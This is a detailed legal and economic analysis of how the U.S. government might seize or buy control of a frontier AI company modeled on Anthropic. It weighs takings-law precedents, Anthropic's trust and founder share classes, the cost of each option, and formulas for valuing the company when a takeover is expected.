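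If B gave away 5 percent, its investors would lose about $50 billion. Their most direct complaint would be against B's directors for giving away company property. The directors could answer that good relations with the government justified the gift, and judges usually defer to business decisions of this kind.

The government can also ask for control and leave the profits to investors. A golden share lets its holder veto certain decisions, often with no claim on profits. The U.S. government received one in U.S. Steel in 2025, when it allowed the Japanese company Nippon Steel to buy the firm. For AI, Avi-Yonah prefers either a golden share or public-utility regulation, because he sees control as the main benefit of public ownership. The government can get a golden share for almost nothing when a company needs its approval for a deal, but a company that needs no approval would have little reason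 to agree.

### The AIG rescue

The leading case on a government taking a stake in a company in return for aid came from the 2008 financial crisis. That September, the insurer American International Group (AIG) was days from bankruptcy. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York agreed to lend it up to $85 billion at a high interest rate, but the government also demanded 79.9 percent of the company's equity, and AIG's board accepted. Starr International, a large shareholder run by AIG's former chief executive Maurice Greenberg, later sued the United States for tens of billions of dollars.

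In 2015 a judge of the Court of Federal Claims ruled that the Federal Reserve's demand for the equity was an illegal exaction, meaning that the government had obtained money or property without legal authority. AIG's board had consented, but that did not make the demand legal. The judge still awarded Starr nothing, because AIG would have gone bankrupt without the loan and its shareholders would probably have lost everything.

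The federal appeals court rejected the suit in 2017 for a different reason, holding that the claim belonged to AIG because the new equity had harmed the company and all its shareholders together. AIG's board had already decided not to sue, so Starr could not sue in its place. The court therefore threw out the finding of illegality without deciding whether it was correct.

The trial judge's reason for awarding nothing would not help the government against a healthy AI company. If officials demanded 79.9 percent of A in return for a license it had not needed before, A could show that it had been worth $1.5 trillion without their help. But a company that had run out of money to pay for its data centers would be in much the same position as AIG. The appeals court's reasoning is worse for investors because it could apply to healthy companies too. If the government gained control of A's board before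 anyone sued, the investors might have to show that the board was too compromised to decide for itself.

### Supervision and the profit sweep

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are shareholder-owned companies that Congress created to support the mortgage market. In September 2008, as losses mounted, their regulator placed them in conservatorship, which let it run the companies without formally taking their shares. The Treasury promised them large sums. In return, it received the right to buy 79.9 percent of their ordinary shares for almost nothing, along with preferred stock that paid a 10 percent dividend.

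By 2012 Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had drawn about $187 billion from the Treasury and were becoming profitable again. Their regulator and the Treasury then replaced the 10 percent dividend owed to the Treasury with a payment of nearly all the companies' profits, which investors called the "net worth sweep". Over the next four years the Treasury received about $124 billion more than it would have under the old dividend. The other shareholders kept their shares but could expect no profits while the arrangement lasted.

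Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac shareholders sued over the "net worth sweep", which sent nearly all of the companies' profits to the Treasury, and lost most of their claims. In *Collins v. Yellen* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the regulator could agree to the sweep because the statute let it act in the public's interest as well as the companies'. In *Fairholme Funds v. United States* (2022), the federal appeals court rejected the takings claims because shareholders in such closely regulated companies had no right to keep the government out once a conservatorship began. In 2023, a jury awarded shareholders about $612 million, or about half of 1 percent of the extra money the Treasury had received, on the separate ground that the regulator had breached an implied duty of fair dealing.

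Conservatorship is probably the cheapest lawful way to capture a company's profits, but A does not meet the conditions it depends on. Congress had chartered Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, their shareholders knew that a regulator could take control, and the companies needed public money. No statute lets an agency run an AI company. Congress could pass one, and people who bought A's shares afterwards would have little ground to complain about an ordinary conservatorship. Existing investors could argue that a profitable company with no bailout had nothing in common with the mortgage firms. If the government ran A to collect its profits, a court would be more likely to compare the case to the wartime seizure of coal mines, whose owners the government had to pay.

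### Forced sales

Congress can also order owners to sell to someone else. Citing national security, it passed a law in April 2024 that gave ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, 270 days to sell the app's American business. Without a sale, app stores and hosting companies could no longer support the app in the United States. TikTok argued that the law took its property, but a federal appeals court disagreed because ByteDance could sell the business and so would not lose all of its value. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, rejecting a free-speech challenge, and did not rule on the takings claim.

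After several delays, ByteDance transferred control of TikTok's American business in January 2026 to a joint venture led by investors including Oracle, and kept a stake of just under 20 percent. Vice President Vance had valued the business at about $14 billion, far below many outside estimates. A seller with a deadline and few permitted buyers should expect a low price, but the government did not owe ByteDance any compensation for the lost value.

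Congress could use a similar law to remove a hostile foreign owner from an AI company. It would have more trouble justifying an order against A's ordinary American shareholders, whose ownership poses no comparable threat. An antitrust breakup of a monopoly also forces owners to sell, but a court must normally find a violation first. Hardly anyone could buy a company worth $1.5 trillion within 270 days. If the government were the only permitted buyer and set the price, the sale would be a taking, and A's investors could claim the rest of the market value.

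### Bans and emergencies

The government can forbid a dangerous activity without compensating the people who profit from it. When Kansas banned making beer in the 1880s, a brewer named Peter Mugler complained that his brewery had lost most of its value. The Supreme Court held in 1887 that a ban on using property in a way that harms the public's health, morals or safety is not a taking. Later cases have narrowed this rule, especially for land that a ban leaves worthless, but it still helps a government that stops an AI company from selling a dangerous model.

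A temporary ban is even easier to defend. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that a 32-month halt to building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking, even though owners could build nothing in the meantime. Anthropic's suspension of its models in June 2026 was much shorter, since the government lifted its restrictions at the end of the month, so a claim for the lost sales would probably fail.

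In an emergency, the government may destroy property without paying for it. As Japanese forces approached Manila in December 1941, the US Army destroyed oil companies' storage terminals so the enemy could not use them. It paid for the fuel and vehicles it had taken but refused to pay for the terminals. The Supreme Court upheld the refusal in *United States v. Caltex* (1952), comparing the Army's act to pulling down a house to stop a fire from spreading. Two justices dissented, arguing that the public should bear the cost of property destroyed for its benefit.

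By this reasoning, officials could probably delete A's model weights without paying if someone was about to use the model to carry out a devastating attack and nothing milder would stop it. A general worry about the next model would not be enough, because the exception depends on an immediate danger. Keeping a copy for the government's own use would also undermine the officials' defense, since they would be acquiring the property as well as destroying A's copy.

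The same distinction explains why the government owed nothing to the owners of gold mines it closed during the Second World War but had to pay the owners of coal mines it seized and ran. A safety ban on A's research would resemble the gold mine closures, but moving that research, along with A's chips and models, into a government laboratory would resemble the coal seizures.

Congress followed this distinction when it made nuclear materials a government monopoly in 1946. It banned private ownership and provided just compensation for the materials and patents it took over. A government that banned private AI projects and then started its own from scratch might owe less, because it would take nothing directly from A. But if it banned A's research and then bought the company at the resulting lower price, A's investors could invoke valuation rules that limit how much a buyer may profit from a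 price drop its own plans caused.

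## Choosing what to take

A government that accepts it must pay compensation can still pay less by taking only part of the company. It could buy all of company A's shares for $1.5 trillion, buy 51 percent of them, take only the shares that carry control, or take only assets such as the model weights, chips and buildings. The cost and effect of each option depend on who controls A. Suppose A has the same control structure as Anthropic.

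### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic's board has seven directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, holds the only Class T share and uses it to elect four of them. The trustees also choose their own successors. The seven co-founders own a limited liability company that holds the only Class F share. Zinner (2026) explains in *Anthropic After the IPO* that this share carries 50.1 percent of the general shareholder vote, which elects the other three directors. Neither share gives its holder any claim on the company's money.

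Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that issuing more stock does not reduce the founders' 50.1 percent of the vote. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote, their votes are divided in the same proportion as those of the Class A shares that the public can buy.

The Class A shares carry only 49.9 percent of the vote, so the founders could still outvote a government that bought all of them. Buying 51 percent of A's fully diluted stock would cost about $0.77 trillion and would not, by itself, bring control. That option gives control only at companies where voting power is proportional to ownership.

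### Porcaro's argument

The same structure may let the government gain control much more cheaply. *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* (Porcaro, 2026) starts with an imaginary company that has 100 million shares worth $2 each. Taking all the shares costs $200 million, while taking 51 percent gives the government control for $102 million. At Anthropic, the government could gain control by taking just the T and F shares. It would owe something for them, since control is valuable, but perhaps far less than the $1.4 trillion valuation Anthropic was seeking at the time.

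Porcaro also thinks the other shareholders would have a weak claim. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance investors' profits against a stated public purpose. It also warned investors that the trust might act against their financial interests. Porcaro presents the seizure as a possibility and expects that shareholders would sue, engineers might leave, and a court might be skeptical of such a novel approach.

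### What votes sell for

Voting rights usually sell for little compared with the value of the company they control. Porcaro points out that Alphabet's nonvoting shares trade at only a slight discount to shares with one vote. This is weak evidence, because Alphabet's founders hold enough ten-vote shares to outvote everyone else, so an ordinary vote carries little influence.

Sales of whole companies and controlling stakes are more informative. In Skydance's 2025 merger with Paramount, outside investors could receive $23 for a voting share and $15 for a nonvoting one. The voting price was 53 percent higher, but because Paramount had only about 41 million voting shares and more than 600 million nonvoting ones, the extra $8 per voting share came to about 3 percent of the value of all the shares.

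Dyck and Zingales (2004), in *Private Benefits of Control*, studied 393 sales of controlling stakes in 39 countries. They calculated how much more each buyer paid than the stake's market value just after the sale became public. This premium averaged 14 percent of the whole company's value, but only about 1 percent in the United States, probably because American law limits what a controlling owner can extract at other shareholders' expense.

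For A, 1 percent would be $15 billion, 3 percent $45 billion, and 14 percent $210 billion. But the buyers in those deals wanted control mainly to make money. A rival or a foreign government might pay far more to direct A's research or shut it down, though antitrust and national security law would probably exclude them. If the trust's rules forbid it to sell the T share, the price would be lower still, because courts usually value property subject to the restrictions that bind its owner. The lower half of the range therefore seems more likely, although no court has priced shares like these.

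If the government buys the whole company, A's ordinary investors would probably ask for a control premium. Buyers of listed American companies often pay 20 to 40 percent above the market price, and a 30 percent premium would raise A's price to $1.95 trillion. The government could reply that these investors' shares never carried control, so the $1.5 trillion market price already covers everything they own. It could also argue that private buyers pay a premium partly to persuade reluctant owners, while a government using eminent domain doesn't need their agreement. Investors would have a better claim at a company with one class of shares, because their shares together carry control.

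### Losses to the other shareholders

Suppose the government pays $45 billion for the control shares, and A's ordinary shares then fall by 40 percent because investors expect defense work to come before profit. The fall would cost ordinary shareholders $600 billion, about 13 times what the government paid. Their claim to compensation would be weak because the loss is indirect, and warnings like Anthropic's would weaken it further. But those warnings concerned a trust with a fixed purpose, so investors could argue that they had never accepted the risk of control by a government with its own military and political aims.

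The best precedent for A's ordinary investors may be *Armstrong v. United States* (1960). Suppliers to a Maine boatbuilder had liens on unfinished Navy boats, which gave them the right to have the boats sold to cover unpaid bills. When the builder defaulted, the government took title to the boats. The suppliers could not enforce a lien against the government, so the Supreme Court held that it had taken their liens and owed them payment. A's investors could similarly argue that the government had taken their right to sue a controlling owner who abuses its power, because the federal government is immune from many lawsuits. The comparison is imperfect, because the suppliers lost the entire value of their liens, while A's investors would keep shares worth $0.9 trillion and might still be able to sue the directors.

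The founders of A might also claim compensation if taking the F share lowers the value of their ordinary shares. When the government takes part of a farm, it must also pay for any resulting fall in the value of the land the farmer keeps. The founders' holdings could be similar to those of Anthropic's founders, who each own about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offering price. The government would answer that the founders own the ordinary shares personally while their LLC owns the F share, so no single owner has lost part of a larger holding.

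A court could also decide that the government had taken the whole business, as with the coal mines it seized and ran in 1943. Control of A's board would let the government run A in much the same way. A court would be less likely to accept this comparison if A kept selling its products and its investors kept the profits, and more likely to accept it if the new directors canceled commercial products and turned A's computing power over to government projects.

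### Whether the votes survive a seizure

Companies often write rules that remove a share's special powers when it changes hands. The front summary of Anthropic's registration statement includes a conversion rule for nonvoting Class N shares, but none for Classes T and F. The charter and two agreements, one for the trust and one for the founders, set out the terms of Classes T and F in detail. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, lists all three documents among the 33 exhibits filed with the prospectus.

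Anthropic has considered what would happen if an outsider acquired the T share. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the directors would still have to follow the rules on the company's public benefit purpose, even if the new holder was not bound by the mission. This suggests the share would keep its power to elect directors. It also means a government holding the share could not simply tell the directors to ignore that purpose.

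The F share looks more fragile. Lichtenberg reports that it disappears if the LLC has fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. If that rule still applied after a seizure, five founders could eliminate the government's new share by resigning from the LLC and staying out for 90 days. The share would also disappear if the government took over the LLC itself and removed the founders.

Without the F share, Class A shareholders would control the general vote. The government could still elect four of the seven directors through the T share, but it could not pass a merger or any other measure that needs shareholder approval. KSL reports that the board would also switch to staggered three-year terms. This could delay changes to its membership.

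The T share alone may not be secure either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together. A government holding only the T share could presumably be overruled in the same way, so it would have good reason to take the F share too. Staff hold special voting stock for limited matters but, as Rijo notes, lose it if they join a rival. Employees who quit in protest and joined a rival would therefore lose some of their power to resist.

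The founders and trustees might try to change the structure before a seizure. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the charter in force shortly before Anthropic's offering required the trust's consent and a supermajority of several share classes to convert the T share into ordinary stock. A similar rule would make a quick conversion difficult, though not impossible.

Congress could override such obstacles by declaring that seized shares keep all their votes, but this could make the seizure more expensive. If the charter would have ended the F share and passed its power to Class A shareholders, the law would deprive them of control they were entitled to. They could then claim compensation for the control itself, as well as for any fall in their share price.

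### Control at OpenAI and Meta

The nonprofit that controls OpenAI also has a large financial stake in it. Porcaro notes that the nonprofit holds 26 percent of the company's stock and can appoint its entire board. At OpenAI's reported valuation of $1.25 trillion, that stake would be worth about $325 billion, although new share sales may reduce the percentage.

The government could try to take only the right to appoint directors and leave the nonprofit its stock. But the nonprofit could then claim compensation for any resulting loss in the stock's value, because it had owned both the stock and the appointment right. If the stock fell by 40 percent, this claim would be worth about $130 billion. Anthropic's trust could not make a similar claim, because its only share has no financial rights.

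Nobody owns a seat on a charity's board, so replacing the nonprofit's own directors might look cheaper. But the nonprofit's stock would still be charitable property, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee the nonprofit, could object if the new directors used the stock for anything other than its charitable purpose.

Founders who control a company through high-vote shares are more expensive to replace because those shares also carry a claim on profits. According to Porcaro, Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13 percent of Meta but has 61 percent of the votes. A 13 percent stake in a company worth $1.5 trillion would cost $195 billion before any control premium.

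### Taking only the assets

Seizing only A's assets looks cheap because the government may avoid paying for the company's staff, customers and prospects. Suppose A's chips and buildings are worth $0.1 trillion, and retraining its current models from scratch would cost $0.05 trillion. The assets would then cost $0.15 trillion, a tenth of A's market value. The owners would argue that the weights are worth far more than the cost of retraining, especially if a rival would pay heavily for them. The larger dispute would be over the remaining $1.35 trillion of going-concern value.

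*Mitchell v. United States* (1925) favors the government. In 1917 the government took the Mitchells' Maryland farmland for an Army weapons-testing ground. The Mitchells had grown and canned a special grade of corn there, and they could not find suitable land elsewhere. The Supreme Court held that the government owed them for the land but not for the lost business, because it had taken only the land and did not want to run the business.

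*Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949) favors the owners. During the Second World War, the Army took over a laundry in Omaha and used it to wash soldiers' clothes for more than three years. The company had no other plant, so it had to stop serving its customers. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that the government had to pay fair rent for the building plus any loss in the value of the company's "trade routes", its established relationships with customers. The Court compared the case to a government takeover of a water company or other utility, where the government must pay for the business as a whole because it keeps the business running and the old owner cannot move it elsewhere.

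If the government used A's chips for weather forecasting and let A rebuild elsewhere, *Mitchell* would probably limit the payment to the value of the assets. If it took all of A's weights and data centers and sold the same services to the same customers, the utility comparison would be much stronger, and the bill could approach $1.5 trillion. Using everything for secret defense research would fall between these cases, because the government would be using A's assets for their original purpose and leaving A almost nothing to sell, but would not be serving A's customers.

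Seizing only a company's model is the cheapest form of asset seizure, but also the least likely to keep the government at the frontier. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, a former technical worker at a leading AI company, argues that a seized model loses its lead within months. Building the next one depends on a few researchers with scarce skills, and many of them are rich enough to quit if they dislike the new arrangement. Customers' requests and feedback also help train later models. In jhallard's imagined conflict between Anthropic and the government, pressure first slows the staff down, then drives some of them away, and finally drives away customers and investors.

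The outcome of this insider's thought experiment is uncertain. A seized model could help government programmers build its successor, since jhallard himself describes how better coding models speed up AI research. Staff would also have fewer places to go if the government took over A, B and C together. But a price based on chips and training costs can still be misleading, because the government would pay about $0.15 trillion for models that might soon be out of date, then have to spend much more on hiring people to build their replacements.

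An asset seizure would also leave A with its unpaid contracts. Anthropic has about $900 billion in long-term commitments, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, according to Zinner. A company with similar commitments and no models to sell might fail, and its suppliers would then compete with its shareholders for the compensation.

### Matching the purchase to the purpose

The table uses the invented figures for A. The top of each range for ordinary shares includes a 30 percent control premium.

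| What the government takes | Rough cost | What it gains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All shares, including the control shares | $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion | Control and all the profits |
| 51 percent of the ordinary shares | $0.77 trillion to $1 trillion | About half the profits, but no control under Anthropic's structure |
| Only the control shares | $15 billion to $210 billion, with a risk of much larger claims | Control if the votes survive, but no profits |
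| Only the assets, for another use | About $0.15 trillion | Chips, buildings and current models, but no guarantee of keeping the staff |
| Only the assets, to continue A's business | Up to $1.5 trillion | The business, if staff and customers stay |

A government that mainly wants to stop dangerous research needs control and has little use for the profits, so the control shares suit it best. One that wants the public to share in AI profits would have to buy ordinary shares, because the control shares would leave every dollar A paid out with private investors.

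The government could also combine the two approaches by taking the control shares and offering to buy any ordinary share at its price before the takeover. Investors who trusted the new managers could stay, and those who sold would have little loss left to claim. The final cost could be anywhere from the price of the control shares to more than $1.5 trillion, depending on how many investors accepted, so the government would need enough money available to buy out every investor.

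## The legal measure of value

Once the government has chosen what to take from company A, a court would set the price if officials and A's investors could not agree on one. The investors might argue for a price based on the company's value for national defense, and officials might argue for the lowest recent share price. American courts have developed rules for valuing taken property over more than a century, mostly in disputes about land, and would have to adapt those rules to a company worth $1.5 trillion.

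### What the owner lost

Compensation depends on the owner's loss, however much the government gains. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Olson v. United States* (1934). Dams in Canada had raised the Lake of the Woods, on the Minnesota border, and the federal government bought the right to flood land along the American shore. The landowners wanted to be paid for the lake's value as a reservoir, and offered to prove that the extra water storage was worth more than $1 million a year to power companies. Olson claimed $16,563 for about 55 acres, but the jury had to ignore the lake's value as a reservoir and awarded him $490.

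The Supreme Court upheld the award. An owner must end up as well off financially as if the government had taken nothing, but no better off. A private buyer could not realistically have used the lake as a reservoir, because that would have required rights from well over a thousand people in two countries. In an earlier case, by contrast, the Court had allowed $5,500 for three islands in the Mississippi River worth about $300 for other purposes, because private owners could use them to catch floating logs.

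If A's military uses made it worth $5 trillion to the country, the government would still owe only the $1.5 trillion that private buyers would pay. Similarly, if merging A, B and C raised their total value from $3 trillion to $3.5 trillion, the owners could claim part of the increase only by showing that the companies could realistically have merged on their own. Antitrust law would make that hard to show.

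An owner who loses nothing receives no compensation. During the First World War, the government formally took control of the country's railroads but left one small company to run its line as before. In *Marion & Rye Valley Ry. Co. v. United States* (1926), the Supreme Court held that the government owed that company no compensation. Taking formal control of A might likewise require very little compensation if its managers, plans and share price stayed the same.

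The price an owner originally paid does not affect compensation either. A founder who paid almost nothing for a share would receive the same amount as a pension fund that paid $100. The U.S. Supreme Court applied this principle to contracts in *Brooks-Scanlon Corp. v. United States* (1924), after the government had taken over a customer's contract for an unfinished ship. The Court valued the contract as of the date it was taken, regardless of how much the customer had paid the builder. Holders of A's convertible notes could cite this case to claim the notes' current value instead of the sum they lent.

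### Price rises caused by the government

Courts normally measure the owner's loss by fair market value, but they leave out any part of the price that comes from the government's own plans. In *United States v. Miller* (1943), the government needed a strip of California land to reroute a railroad around a new reservoir. The area had been mostly brushland, but after the plans became known, developers divided it into lots and a settlement called Boomtown grew up. Congress gave the project final authorization in August 1937, and the government took the strip in December 1938. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the owners could not claim any increase in the land's value after August 1937 that came from the likelihood of the taking.

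If the market value of Company A's shares rose from $1.5 trillion to $1.8 trillion because traders expected a generous buyout, the government would not owe the extra $0.3 trillion.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Cors* (1949) extended this rule to price increases caused by the government's demand for a whole class of property. In March 1942, Cors bought a 47-year-old steam tug from the Coast Guard for $2,875. He spent about $5,700 repairing it, and in October the government requisitioned it for the war. A lower court found that the tug was worth $15,500, including a $5,000 increase that came partly from heavier wartime shipping and partly from the government's need for boats. The Supreme Court ruled that Cors could not claim the "hold-up value" created by the government's urgent demand, but could claim any increase from his repairs or from a general rise in prices. It rejected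 the $15,500 award because the lower court had not worked out how much of the $5,000 increase came from the government's demand.

Justice Frankfurter, joined by two other justices, doubted that anyone could make this calculation. He also pointed out that once the government had taken some tugs, the remaining ones were worth more to any shipping company. Frankfurter had the better economic argument, but the majority's rule is the law. That rule could matter a great deal to AI companies in a war. If the government requisitioned several data centers and the price of chips doubled, the government could refuse to pay the doubled price for A's chips. A would respond that private demand for AI had caused most of the rise, and the court would have to separate the effects of private demand and the requisitions with little evidence.

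### When the market price misleads

Courts can also set the market price aside when it is too hard to find or would be clearly unjust to the owner or the public. The U.S. Supreme Court stated this exception in *United States v. Commodities Trading Corp.* (1950) but applied it cautiously. In 1944 the War Department had requisitioned about 760,000 of the 17 million pounds of black pepper that the company was holding until prices rose. The legal maximum price was 6.63 cents a pound, the company claimed 22 cents, and a lower court awarded 15.

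The Supreme Court allowed only 6.63 cents. The lower court had included a "retention value" because the company might have received a higher price by waiting until price controls ended. The Supreme Court objected that nobody knew when the controls would end or what pepper would then cost. It also thought that paying for retention value would reward owners who refused to sell during a war.

Many AI investors are waiting for a much larger payoff than the pepper company was. They expect an advanced-AI scenario, in which AI reaches or exceeds human ability at most work and its developers earn accordingly. An investor who had planned to hold A's shares for ten years could not claim the price the shares might reach by then. The current price already reflects what buyers think of that possibility, so adding a separate amount for it would count it twice. The Court did not rule out using forecasts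 of future value in exceptional circumstances.

The case would be a weaker precedent for a government that imposes a price limit on A alone and then buys the company at that price. The wartime limits covered most of the economy, and the law required them to be generally fair. A limit aimed at one company just before a takeover would look like an attempt to avoid paying for it.

Before Anthropic's shares began trading, the research firm New Constructs estimated that the company might be worth as little as $144 billion, according to *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026). If the government relied on such an estimate, investors could defend the market price by citing a federal appeals court's ruling that a market of real buyers counts even if they are mostly speculating. *Uniform Appraisal Standards for Federal Land Acquisitions* (Interagency Land Acquisition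 Conference, 2016) describes the ruling, which concerned land, but the same reasoning fits listed shares.

### Who has the final say

Congress cannot limit the compensation it owes by writing a low price into law. In 1888 it authorized the government to buy a lock and dam that the Monongahela Navigation Company had built in Pennsylvania, and to take them if the company refused to sell. It ordered courts to ignore the company's right to charge tolls when setting the price. A trial court valued the lock and dam at $209,000 on that basis, while the company said they were worth at least $450,000 with the tolls.

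Congress once authorized the government to take a company's lock and dam but excluded the company's right to collect tolls from the compensation. In *Monongahela Navigation Co. v. United States* (1893), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the company was entitled to payment for that right as well. Congress may decide what property the public needs, but judges decide what compensation is just. Courts could therefore ignore an order from Congress to value an AI company without its unreleased models. Congress can still pay more than the Constitution requires, and a generous formula would probably prevent many lawsuits.

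### The valuation date

A company's value can change by hundreds of billions of dollars in a day, so the valuation date matters. Under the federal procedure for taking land quickly, the government files a declaration with a court and deposits its estimate of the compensation. The valuation date is the day it has done both or the day it takes possession, whichever comes first. If it files an ordinary lawsuit and waits for the result, the date is the first day of the trial. These procedures do not cover shares, so Congress would need to write rules for a takeover of A.

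Anthropic's first day of trading illustrates the problem. Investors in the offering paid $83 a share. Constantin reported that the shares opened at $111.50, 34 percent higher, and slipped to about $107 by midday. They closed at just over $97, 17 percent above the offering price (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). The company's fully diluted value fell by roughly $260 billion between the open and the close. SpaceX's shares instead rose during their first day in June, from 11 percent above the offering price at the open to 19 percent above it at the close.

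A court would probably prefer the closing price to the opening price, because a full day's trading gives more evidence of what buyers will pay. It could also reject the $83 offering price, since a company and its banks often set that price low to make sure all the shares sell. But even the closing price came from a market in which only a small part of the company was for sale.

Owners bear the risk of an ordinary fall in value before the valuation date. 24/7 Wall St. reported that a leading index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November 2026. Major American stock indexes were at seven-month lows on the day Anthropic began trading, and Stan linked those lows to worries about the outlook for AI. If A's value had fallen from $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion for the same reasons, the government would owe $1.5 trillion. Officials therefore have a reason to wait for a bad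 market before acting, and none of the rules clearly forbids them from doing so.

News that arrives after the valuation date generally does not change the award. The Interagency Land Acquisition Conference allows federal appraisers to use later market data only to check what buyers and sellers expected at the time. A's former owners could not claim the gain from a major breakthrough announced a week after the takeover unless investors had known enough about the work before the takeover to pay for it.

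### One-day prices and averages

Congress could base the payment on an average price over several months, as British nationalization laws have done. An average is much harder to manipulate than a single day's price, and one unusual day has little effect on it, but it can be out of date.

Suppose A's value falls steadily from $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion over six months. The average is $1.75 trillion, so the government would pay $250 billion more than A was worth on the last day. If A instead rises steadily from $1 trillion to $1.5 trillion, the average is $1.25 trillion and the owners would get $250 billion too little. The Constitution allows the overpayment but probably not the underpayment, since *Olson* requires market value at the time of the taking.

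Congress could offer the six-month average or the price on the valuation date, whichever is higher. That would be legally safe but would cost more than either method alone. An average over about ten trading days would remove much of the daily noise and reflect less outdated information than a six-month average, but a court would probably treat it as evidence of the value on the final day, not as a substitute for that value. Anthropic will not have a six-month average of market prices until May 2027.

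### How an expected takeover changes the price

Investors who expect a takeover will change what they pay for A's shares, which can change the compensation itself. Let V be A's value if the government leaves it alone, q the probability of a takeover, and C the compensation for the whole company. The owners get V with probability 1 − q and C with probability q, so the market price P is:

P = (1 − q)V + qC

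Suppose first that the government promises to pay the market price just before the takeover, so that C = P. Then P = (1 − q)V + qP, so (1 − q)P = (1 − q)V and therefore P = V. The threat of a takeover does not lower the price, because investors expect to receive full value either way. This result does not hold if the takeover is certain (q = 1), because the equation then reduces to P = P, and whatever price investors expect is the price they get.

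Now suppose the government pays only a fraction k of the market price, so that C = kP. The equation becomes P = (1 − q)V + qkP, which gives:

P = (1 − q)V / (1 − qk)

If q = 0.3 and k = 0.5, P is 0.7V divided by 0.85, or about 0.82V. Compensation is half of that, about 0.41V. For A, with V at $1.5 trillion, the price falls to $1.24 trillion and the owners receive $0.62 trillion.

The owners therefore get less than half of what A would have been worth without the threat. If they expected to receive half of $1.5 trillion, they would value A at $1.275 trillion. Half of that is about $0.64 trillion, so they would lower their valuation again, by smaller and smaller amounts, until the price settled at $1.24 trillion.

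The table shows A's price and the compensation for other probabilities, in trillions of dollars.

| Probability of takeover | Price if government pays 90% | Compensation at 90% | Price if government pays 50% | Compensation at 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 1.48 | 1.34 | 1.42 | 0.71 |
| 30% | 1.44 | 1.29 | 1.24 | 0.62 |
| 50% | 1.36 | 1.23 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 1.07 | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

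Even a small discount can cost investors a lot when a takeover is likely, because the market price falls in anticipation of it. If the government pays 90 percent of the market price and the probability of a takeover reaches 80 percent, the owners receive only 64 percent of the company's original value.

The formula assumes that investors agree on V, q and k, care only about the average outcome, and expect a decision soon enough to ignore interest. It also assumes that the price does not affect the probability of a takeover. But a lower price might tempt the government to act, which would raise q and push the price down further. The threat of a takeover could also reduce V, for example if researchers left A for companies that seemed safer from the government.

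### Undoing the fall

A court would try to award V, the value without the threat. For real estate, the Federal Transit Administration's *Guide for Preparing an Appraisal Scope of Work* (2023) tells appraisers to disregard any rise or fall in value caused by the project or by the likelihood that the government would acquire the property. This rule follows a federal statute that does not cover shares. But in a 1961 case about land rights, the Supreme Court held that the government may not benefit from a fall in value caused by the prospect of its own taking. A court would probably apply the same principle to A.

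If investors trusted the court to do this, the price would not fall, because when C equals V the formula gives P = V for any probability of takeover. A large fall would suggest that investors expected a low award or a long wait for payment, or feared that the takeover plans would damage the company.

To estimate V, the court could start with A's price before the takeover became likely and adjust it for changes in the wider market. Suppose A was worth $1.5 trillion at that point and $1.1 trillion on the valuation date. If similar companies that the government did not plan to take had fallen by 10 percent, the court would reduce $1.5 trillion by 10 percent and award $1.35 trillion. Suitable companies would be hard to find, because B faces the same threat as A, and chipmakers might lose business if the government took over their biggest customers.

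The court could also solve the formula for V, which gives V = P(1 − qk) / (1 − q). With P at $1.24 trillion, q at 0.3 and k at 0.5, this returns the original $1.5 trillion. But if the court put the probability q at 0.2, it would award about $1.39 trillion, and if it put it at 0.4, about $1.65 trillion. An error of ten percentage points would change the award by more than $100 billion, so judges would probably use this method only as a check.

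A harder legal question is when courts should start ignoring price changes caused by the government's plans. In *Miller*, the trial judge ignored them only from the date of final authorization. If A's price fell 18 percent because a presidential candidate promised to nationalize it, and Congress passed the law a year later, the government could argue that the early fall came from ordinary politics. Investors could cite the Federal Transit Administration's broader wording, which covers the likelihood of a purchase. Their argument would be good if the promise led directly to the law, but weak if several politicians had merely discussed the idea.

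Other political risks reduce the payment. Reuters linked the fall in AI shares in November 2026 partly to fears that the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data center construction. Such a slowdown would hurt A whether or not the government took it over, so a court would not restore the lost value.

### Value that depends on the government

Much of A's value depends on what the government buys from it or allows it to do. In *Monongahela*, the U.S. Supreme Court required payment for the right to collect tolls at a dam, even though that right came from a state charter. The Court noted that the federal government could charge the same tolls after taking the dam. But in *United States v. Twin City Power Co.* (1956), the Court did not require the government to pay for land's extra value as a hydroelectric site, because that value came from a river under federal control.

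Two five-to-four Supreme Court decisions from 1973 help in valuing government contracts. In *Almota Farmers Elevator & Warehouse Co. v. United States*, a grain company had buildings on land it leased from a railroad. The Court held that the payment for the buildings had to reflect the likelihood that the railroad would renew the lease, because a private buyer would have paid for that prospect. On the same day, in *United States v. Fuller*, the Court held that ranchers could not claim the value their land gained from permits to graze cattle on nearby federal land. The government could cancel those permits at any time without paying.

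A's signed contracts with federal agencies are property, and a court would count their value. Compensation for expected renewals is less certain. If renewals made up $0.15 trillion of A's value, the government could compare them to the grazing permits and refuse to pay for them. A could reply that an agency buying software is an ordinary customer, much like the railroad in *Almota*. This is probably the better argument for routine purchases, but *Cors* would make it much weaker for a sudden wartime increase in orders.

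Export rules limit where A can sell its products, and a court would value A with those limits in place. The Interagency Land Acquisition Conference allows appraisers to consider a looser rule only if the change is reasonably probable and they have concrete evidence, such as permits already granted to similar owners. This test matters mainly for B and C, whose values a court must estimate. A's share price already reflects investors' expectations about future export rules, and a court would have little reason to remove those expectations from the price.

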